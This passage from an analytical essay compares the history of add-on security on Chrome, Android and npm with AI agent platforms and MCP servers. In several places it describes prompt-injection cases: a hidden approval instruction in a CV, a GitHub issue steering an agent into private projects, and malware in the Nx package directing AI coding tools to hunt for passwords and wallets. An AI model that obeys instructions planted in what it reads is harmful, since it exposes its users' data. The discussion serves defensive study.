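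The one Rust flaw also shows why the older defences are still useful. About 4 per cent of Android's Rust code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where programmers can do things the compiler can't check. The flaw was a buffer overflow, but Android's memory allocator had placed inaccessible memory after the buffer, so the overflow would have crashed the program before an attacker could exploit it.

### Why the default for new code matters

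Parameterised queries, automatic escaping and memory-safe languages reduce the number of new flaws that programmers create. A patch removes one flaw after someone has found it. Patching may never reduce the total number of flaws if programmers keep adding them at the same rate, but once they stop, only a finite number remains to be patched.

Android provides the best evidence for this argument, though it isn't a controlled experiment. Google, which has promoted Rust heavily, acknowledges that parallel work on its older code may have contributed to the fall in memory errors. The timing still fits the change of language better than patching or mitigation, both of which Google had pursued for years while memory errors made up most of its vulnerabilities. The evidence on SQL injection and cross-site scripting is weaker, because it is mainly experts' judgements, which MITRE's ranking partly contradicts.

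A safe method can exist for years without becoming the default, as parameterised queries did. The burden on developers seems to explain much of the difference in how readily safe methods are adopted. SoftBound required developers to accept much slower programs, whereas automatic escaping saved them work. Rust also took little effort to use once Google's developers knew it. Vander Stoep reports that Rust changes spent about 25 per cent less time in code review than C++ changes, and that Google had to withdraw medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often.

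### Command injection and path traversal in agents

The ordinary flaws that dominate advisories for agent platforms have remedies of this kind. A program can avoid command injection by giving the operating system the name of another program and a list of arguments, without using a shell. Each argument then remains a single argument whatever characters it contains, like the value in a parameterised query. The program being started may still treat an argument as an option, as happened with Anthropic's Git server, but many programs accept a double dash to mark the end of the options.

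The operating system can block path traversal. Since 2020, Linux has let a program require that a file's path never leave a chosen folder, even through a link. A check of this kind would have prevented the flaw in Anthropic's Filesystem server, which checked whether a requested path began with the allowed folder's path and so also accepted neighbouring folders whose names began the same way.

Developers of MCP servers mostly have to know about these methods and choose them, as web programmers once had to remember to use escaping. The software kits could make safe methods the default, as they already have with protection against DNS rebinding. For example, a developer might declare that a tool accepts "a file inside this folder", and the kit would either open the file safely or refuse to open it. Coding agents could spread safe methods just as quickly as unsafe ones, depending on which they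 use by default.

Agent platforms are still too new to rely on age to reduce their flaws. OpenClaw's entire code base is younger than the 2.5 years that the average Android vulnerability survived. The code its maintainers add now will largely determine how many flaws remain in two or three years.

### Whether prompt injection can have the same kind of remedy

In December 2025 David C argued that it is dangerous to think of prompt injection as another form of SQL injection. The two are similar in that data acts as an instruction. In his example, a recruiter's system prompts a model to judge whether each CV meets the requirements, and a candidate hides a sentence in his CV instructing the model to approve it.

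A database has fixed rules for what counts as a command, so a parameterised query can guarantee that user input is never run as one. Browsers also follow a fixed rule, displaying `&lt;` as a visible character and never treating it as the start of a tag. A language model has no such rule. It predicts the next token from all the text so far, so marking text as coming from outside may influence the model but can't guarantee that it will ignore instructions in that text. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection.

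He is equally doubtful about blocking known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. MySpace's filter failed for much the same reason, even though its task was easier, since browsers follow rules that an engineer could write down with enough time.

He proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A developer can fix an ordinary confused deputy by making it check on whose behalf it is acting, but a model can't reliably make that check. The developer should therefore assume that an attacker can direct the model to use any of its tools, and limit them accordingly. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the task may be unsuitable for a language model.

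One reply is that a boundary outside the model can do the job of a parameterised query. David C himself recommends safeguards of this kind, citing Debenedetti and colleagues' work on CaMeL, so the disagreement is mainly about how much they can achieve. He also likes a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, "the privileges it has drops to that of the party".

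Under the rule, the agent in the GitHub attack of May 2025 would have started with its owner's access to both public and private projects. When it opened an issue posted by a stranger, the platform would have reduced its access to what that stranger had, which didn't include the private projects. The model might still have followed the malicious instruction and tried to open them, but the platform would have blocked the attempt. Ordinary code makes this decision, so rewording the issue wouldn't have helped the attacker.

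The same rule would prevent some legitimate work. Suppose a customer emails to ask when her order will arrive. An agent with only the customer's privileges can't search the company's order records unless the company has built a tool that shows each customer her own orders. Building such a tool is sensible, but the company would have to do it for every kind of request. An agent that reads messages from several people would presumably be limited to actions that every one of them is allowed to take, which could leave it able to do very little.

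SQL injection was easier to fix because the library's search never needed an author's name to act as a command, so separating names from commands didn't limit the search. But users often want an agent to act on outside text, such as setup steps on a web page or a request in a colleague's email. A boundary can ensure that the text triggers only permitted actions, but not that a permitted action is the one the user would have wanted, because that depends on what the text means.

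Overhead is another obstacle to making such designs the default, and it was considerable for CaMeL. If agent developers are as sensitive to overhead as C developers were, few will adopt CaMeL for general use. Simple rules on recipients and privileges add less overhead, so they are more likely to become standard, beginning with agents that do one narrow job and need few permissions.

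## How browsers, smartphones and package registries came to control add-ons

Browser extensions, phone apps and npm packages are code, often written by strangers, that runs with a user's authority, and they existed long before AI agents. The companies that distribute them took years to work out how much to restrict that authority, and users and developers disliked some of the results.

### Browser extensions

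An extension is a small program that adds a feature to a browser, such as ad blocking. In Firefox's early design, an extension could do whatever its user could do on the computer, including reading any file and starting other programs. In *Protecting Browsers from Extension Vulnerabilities* (2010), Barth, Saxena and Boodman examined 25 popular Firefox extensions and found that 88 per cent did not need all of this access. They worried more about buggy extensions than hostile ones, because a malicious web page could exploit a bug in a harmless extension to take over the machine.

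Their remedy was to divide each extension into parts, and Google built Chrome's extension system on that design. Mirian's *Chrome extension system* describes the parts. Content scripts read and change web pages but have no special privileges. The core can use browser functions, such as opening tabs, but only those on a list of permissions that the user accepts at installation. To do anything privileged, a content script has to send a message to the core. A few extensions also include an ordinary program that can do anything on the machine.

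Chrome also runs content scripts in what its developers call isolated worlds. *Academic paper on Chromium extensions* (Boodman, 2010) explains that a page's own code and an extension's script can both change the page and see each other's changes, but can't pass each other references to their functions or variables. A hostile page therefore can't replace a function the extension trusts with one of its own. The protection added only 0.8 milliseconds to page load time, although each access to the page's contents took a third longer.

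In *An Evaluation of the Google Chrome Extension Security Architecture*, Carlini, Felt and Wagner (2012) tested how well this worked by reviewing 100 Chrome extensions by hand, the 50 most popular and 50 chosen at random. They found 70 flaws in 40 extensions. Only three extensions had a flaw in a content script, largely because of isolation. Developers often inserted untrusted text into a page as HTML, the mistake that causes cross-site scripting. This caused 20 serious flaws in the core. Six content scripts contained the same mistake, but the inserted code ran with the website's powers and never reached the extension.

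How well the division into parts worked depended more on the developer. Carlini and colleagues took 61 extensions whose content scripts were sound and asked what an attacker could do after taking over a script. In 23 of them, the core would have used some or all of its privileges at the script's request. AdBlock's core, for example, ran any function the script named, including one that executed any code it received. Those cores were confused deputies, like the parts of OpenClaw that sent credentials wherever a caller asked.

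Permissions limited the damage but did not prevent it. Of the 27 extensions with a flaw in the core, 12 would have given an attacker access to every website the user visited, and the other 15 would have given less access. Without permissions, an attacker could have gained the browser's full privileges through any of the 27.

The most useful finding for later platforms is that 31 of the 100 extensions had a flaw that the developer could have avoided by following one of two simple, optional practices, using encrypted connections or inserting plain text as text. Carlini and colleagues therefore argued for compulsory rules. They calculated that banning both scripts loaded over unencrypted connections and scripts written directly into HTML would have prevented 47 of the 50 flaws in extension cores. The second ban would have broken 79 of the 100 extensions, but their developers could have repaired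 all of them without major changes. Partly because of this study, Google made rules of this kind compulsory from Chrome 18, at first only for extensions that used new features.

Compulsory rules mattered even more because reporting flaws one at a time worked poorly. Carlini and colleagues reached 32 developers, and 19 had fixed their extensions by February 2012, but several of the repaired extensions had new flaws by then.

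None of this was designed to stop malicious authors. As browsers became harder to attack, malware authors started tricking users into installing extensions from the official stores, according to *Subtle change could see a reduction in installation of malicious Chrome extensions* (Grooten, 2018). *Hulk* (2014), a test of 48,000 extensions from Chrome's store, found a malicious one with 5.5 million users.

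Google was already searching for such extensions. *Trends and Lessons from Three Years Fighting Malicious Extensions* (Jagpal, Dingle and colleagues, 2015) reports that the company detected 9,523 malicious extensions in three years, nearly 10 per cent of all submissions. It removed half of them within 25 minutes of their creation. Fewer than 100 escaped early detection, but these infected more than 50 million users. A store can catch nearly every malicious submission and still leave many users infected, because the harm depends on how many people install the ones it misses.

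Google then restricted how extensions reached users. Since 2012, it had let websites offer an extension through a pop-up on their own pages, a feature called inline installation. Chromium Blog's *Further protecting users from deceptive or confusing inline installation* (2018) reports that complaints fell by 65 per cent after Google began disabling the feature for extensions that used it deceptively. Complaints continued, and in June 2018 Google ended inline installation for new extensions. Wagner (2018), a product manager for the extensions platform, told developers of existing extensions to link to the store before Chrome 71. BetaNews' *Google doubles down on Chrome extension security by blocking inline installations* quotes Google as citing "large volumes of complaints" about extensions that changed the browser unexpectedly.

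More rules followed that October. Tom's Guide's *Chrome Has a Malware Problem, and Google Needs to Fix It* lists a ban on deliberately unreadable code, tighter limits on permissions, mandatory two-factor login for developers (a password plus a second proof of identity), and a way for users to restrict an extension to sites they choose.

Manifest V3, a new version of the extension rules that Google opened to developers in January 2021, drew more objections than any other change. It banned extensions from downloading code to run after review. It also stopped most extensions from blocking web requests with their own code, as the most capable ad blockers did, and made them give the browser a list of blocking rules instead. Google argued that this improved privacy and speed. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, replied that a malicious extension could still watch the requests,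 so honest developers would lose more than criminals. That objection was sound for web requests, but the ban on downloaded code closed a gap in review.

Abuse continued after all of these changes. Sophos' *Google pulls 500 malicious Chrome extensions after researcher tip-off* describes extensions that had reached millions of users before an outside researcher noticed them. *What is in the Chrome Web Store?* (2024) found that extensions with security problems stayed in the store for years and affected almost 350 million users. That figure includes vulnerable and policy-breaking extensions as well as malware, so it overstates how many people installed malware. *It's not Easy* (2025) cites the same findings as evidence that harmful extensions still get past Google's vetting.

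### Android apps

Android began with stronger isolation than either browser. Each app ran in its own sandbox and needed permission to use the camera, read contacts or send text messages. But almost anyone could publish an app, and users could also install apps from other companies' markets.

*Dissecting Android Malware* (Zhou and Jiang, 2012) covers 1,260 malicious samples from 49 families that appeared between August 2010 and October 2011. Eighty-six per cent were legitimate apps that attackers had taken apart, combined with malware and republished. The makers of one family repackaged Google's tool for removing DroidDream, earlier malware that had reached the official market in March 2011. The attacker behind the fake Postmark server later used the same method.

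Some malware families evaded scans before installation by using a host app that contained no malware and fetched the harmful part later. AnserverBot, for instance, read it in encrypted form from a public blog post. Of four antivirus products that Zhou and Jiang tested in November 2011, the best detected 79.6 per cent of the samples and the worst 20.2 per cent. More than a third of the samples also carried exploits for Android itself, which let them bypass permissions.

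The other samples needed the user's agreement. Android showed the full list of permissions once, just before installation, and the user could accept them all or cancel. For *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 users online and held laboratory sessions with 25 to study whether people read the list. In both groups, 17 per cent paid attention to the permissions during an installation. Only 3 per cent of survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant, and 42 per cent of laboratory participants didn't know that permissions existed.

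The laboratory group was small, but the attention rate is more believable because the two studies recruited people in different ways and got the same result. Felt and colleagues didn't conclude that permissions were useless. A fifth of the laboratory participants could describe a specific occasion when they had canceled an installation because of its permissions, and these people might protect others by writing reviews.

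Google changed app review and permission requests separately. In February 2012 it announced an automatic scanner for its app market, and in March 2015 it said that staff had begun reviewing apps before publication. Android 6.0, released in October 2015, moved the more sensitive permission requests from installation to when an app first needed access. Users could then deny an app access to the microphone and still use the app, or grant access and withdraw it later.

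DroidDream and similar outbreaks probably prompted the scanner. No single attack explains the new permission prompts, though research by Felt and colleagues, among others, had already shown that the old ones failed. The new prompts also reached users slowly, because apps built for older versions of Android still got all their permissions at installation, and Google's store accepted updates to such apps until late 2018.

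A run-time prompt shows the user what an app is requesting access to, but does not reliably show how the app will use that access. Joker, a malware family that signed people up for paid services, kept getting into Google's store under new names for years after Android 6.0. Some of its apps posed as messaging tools, so their requests to read text messages looked normal.

### npm packages

npm, which dates from 2010, had weaker protection than Chrome or Android. A package could read any file the developer could, and could run its own script during installation. No one vetted the code.

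*Small World with High Risks* (Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues, 2019) showed how far one bad npm package could spread. In 2018, the average package depended directly on only 2.8 others, but those had dependencies of their own, so installing it meant trusting about 80 packages published by about 40 people.

The danger was also concentrated in a few accounts, because an attacker who controlled 20 particular maintainers' accounts could reach more than half of all npm packages. Zimmermann and colleagues chose those 20 with a simple method that may have missed a group with even greater reach.

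Attackers exploited maintainers' control over packages in two incidents in 2018. In July someone took over the account of a maintainer of eslint-scope, part of a popular tool for checking code, and released a version that tried to send local files to a remote server. In the other incident, an attacker persuaded the maintainer of event-stream to hand over publishing rights. More than 1,100 packages had at least as much reach as event-stream, and Zimmermann and colleagues predicted that similar or worse attacks would succeed.

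They also estimated that vetting about 140 maintainers would halve the average number of unvetted people behind a package. Vetting code would be harder, since a single new release of each of the 400 most popular packages would involve more than 100,000 changed lines.

npm had offered two-factor login since 2017, but few maintainers used it. After attackers hijacked several popular packages in the autumn of 2021, GitHub, which had bought npm the year before, made it compulsory. It began in February 2022 with the maintainers of the 100 packages on which most others depended, and later extended the rule to other widely used packages.

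In April 2023 npm added signed provenance. The service that builds a package signs a statement recording which source code and build instructions it used, so anyone can check that the published package came from them. This exposes an attacker who uploads a package from his own laptop with a stolen password. Provenance doesn't show that the source code is harmless, and it remained optional.

The attacks of September 2025 got around both protections. A fake support email tricked the maintainer of chalk, debug and other very popular packages into entering his password and second-factor code on a fake site. The attacker immediately used them to publish malicious versions. A week later, a worm called Shai-Hulud began searching infected machines for credentials. If it found a token for publishing on npm, it released infected versions of the token owner's other packages. Many of these tokens were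 made for automated publishing and worked without a second factor. GitHub removed more than 500 packages.

A second version infected hundreds more in November. GitHub revoked the old long-lived tokens in December and urged developers to switch to credentials that expire after each release. It had announced this plan after the first worm, and developers were still changing over when the second arrived.

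Developers also still face the older problem of neglected code. In a survey reported in *Understanding npm Developers' Practices, Challenges, and Recommendations for Secure Package Development* (2026), some said that widely used packages nobody maintains are a threat. Others complained of "too much noise" from security alerts, which made the serious ones hard to find.

### How long control took

| Platform | Opened | First large abuse | Main control on malicious add-ons |
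|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome extensions | December 2009 | By August 2014 (under 5 years) | June 2018 (8.5 years) |
| Android apps | October 2008 | March 2011 (2.4 years) | October 2015 (7 years) |
| npm packages | January 2010 | July 2018 (8.5 years) | February 2022 (12 years) |

Each platform's opening date is when the public could first use it. For Chrome, the first large abuse is dated by the publication of *Hulk*, which documents a single malicious extension with millions of users, so the abuse itself must have begun earlier. For Android, the date is when DroidDream appeared in the official market, and for npm, it is when eslint-scope was attacked. The removal of left-pad, a tiny package whose absence broke many others in March 2016, doesn't count as abuse because its author wasn't attacking anyone.

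The last column depends even more on judgement. It takes the main control to be the end of inline installation for Chrome, run-time permissions for Android and the first compulsory two-factor login for npm. Choosing Android's scanner instead would make its figure 3.3 years. Choosing Chrome's isolation would make its figure zero, since extensions had it from the start, but isolation protected users from buggy extensions and did little about hostile ones.

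By the dates in the table, browsers, smartphones and package registries each came to control add-ons roughly four years after the first large abuse. Three cases can't establish a general delay, especially when the dates depend on which events are counted as the first large abuse and as the start of control.

### Whether agents will follow the same course

Agent platforms launched with the same conditions that had caused trouble on older platforms. Almost anyone could publish an add-on, add-ons ran with broad authority, and nobody examined them closely first. Kraishan notes that MCP's registry largely lacks the signing, provenance and malware review that package registries developed over a decade.

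However, abuse came much sooner to OpenClaw, where the ClawHavoc campaign reached the skill registry about ten weeks after the platform's release. Criminals could rent finished malware and already knew how to disguise it, so they had little to invent. The intervals seen on older platforms are therefore a poor guide to how soon a new agent platform will face its first serious attack.

The comparison with earlier platforms supports some predictions. Developers of agent tools will often skip optional security practices, as extension developers and npm maintainers did, so requiring such practices should work better than recommending them. Better review will remove most malicious add-ons, but the few it misses will cause much of the harm. As registries make it harder for strangers to publish malware, attackers will probably put more effort into hijacking developers whom users already trust. On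 npm, attackers did this even before publishing became difficult, because a popular package already had many users they could target.

Felt and colleagues' results also suggest that a list of permissions shown when someone connects an MCP server will protect only a minority of users. Asking at the moment of use gives the user more context, but an agent may need dozens of permissions in an hour, far more than a phone app needs. Evidence from Android can't show whether people would keep reading prompts at that rate.

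Other lessons transfer less well because agents follow instructions in plain language. Google could ban unreadable code because legitimate extensions rarely need it, but a registry can't ban ordinary English. Chrome's isolated worlds also have no close equivalent inside a model, where the user's request and a stranger's text share one context. Isolation's success in Chrome is a good reason to separate an agent's tools from one another, but not a reason to expect prompt injection to decline.

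An agent can also act across many companies' services. Android controls the phone's microphone and can refuse an app access to it, whereas an agent may hold one company's token for email, another's for files and a third's for payments, and each service receives only its own requests. If an attacker uses the agent to read a file through one service and email it through another, both requests can look normal on their own. Only the application running the agent is well placed to observe the whole sequence.

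No single company controls MCP's add-ons, either. Google could end inline installation in Chrome, and GitHub could revoke every old npm token, because each owned its platform. MCP belongs to a foundation, many companies write its clients, and its servers appear in several marketplaces with different rules. Strict rules in one MCP registry could well push malicious servers to another. Android offers partial evidence of this risk. Of the 49 malware families that Zhou and Jiang studied, 35 appeared only in markets other than Google's, though the researchers searched those markets actively, which may have inflated the number.

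AI now helps both attackers and defenders, which was barely true in the earlier cases. In August 2025, malware in a hijacked npm package called Nx instructed the AI coding tools on its victims' machines to search for passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. AI can also read every new skill and update, which would help with the vetting that Zimmermann and colleagues thought was too much to do by hand. But a skill's text can mislead a language model that reviews it. The earlier cases don't show whether attackers or defenders will gain more.

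These histories also can't show when agent add-ons will be under control, or whether they will be. Chrome extensions, Android apps and npm packages are easy to study because all three platforms survived and became large enough for their owners to pay for repairs. Browsers dropped Java applets and Flash, which had let websites run powerful code, after years of patches failed to make them safe enough. *CrossFire* (Buyukkayhan, Onarlioglu and colleagues, 2017) showed that extensions built for Firefox's original system still had no isolation from one another, so a malicious one could carry out its attack through an innocent one's functions. Mozilla abandoned that system in November 2017, and many extensions never made it to the replacement. Leaving out such cases makes successful repair look like the normal outcome. Some agent platforms may also disappear, or give way to incompatible replacements,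 before anyone brings their add-ons under control.
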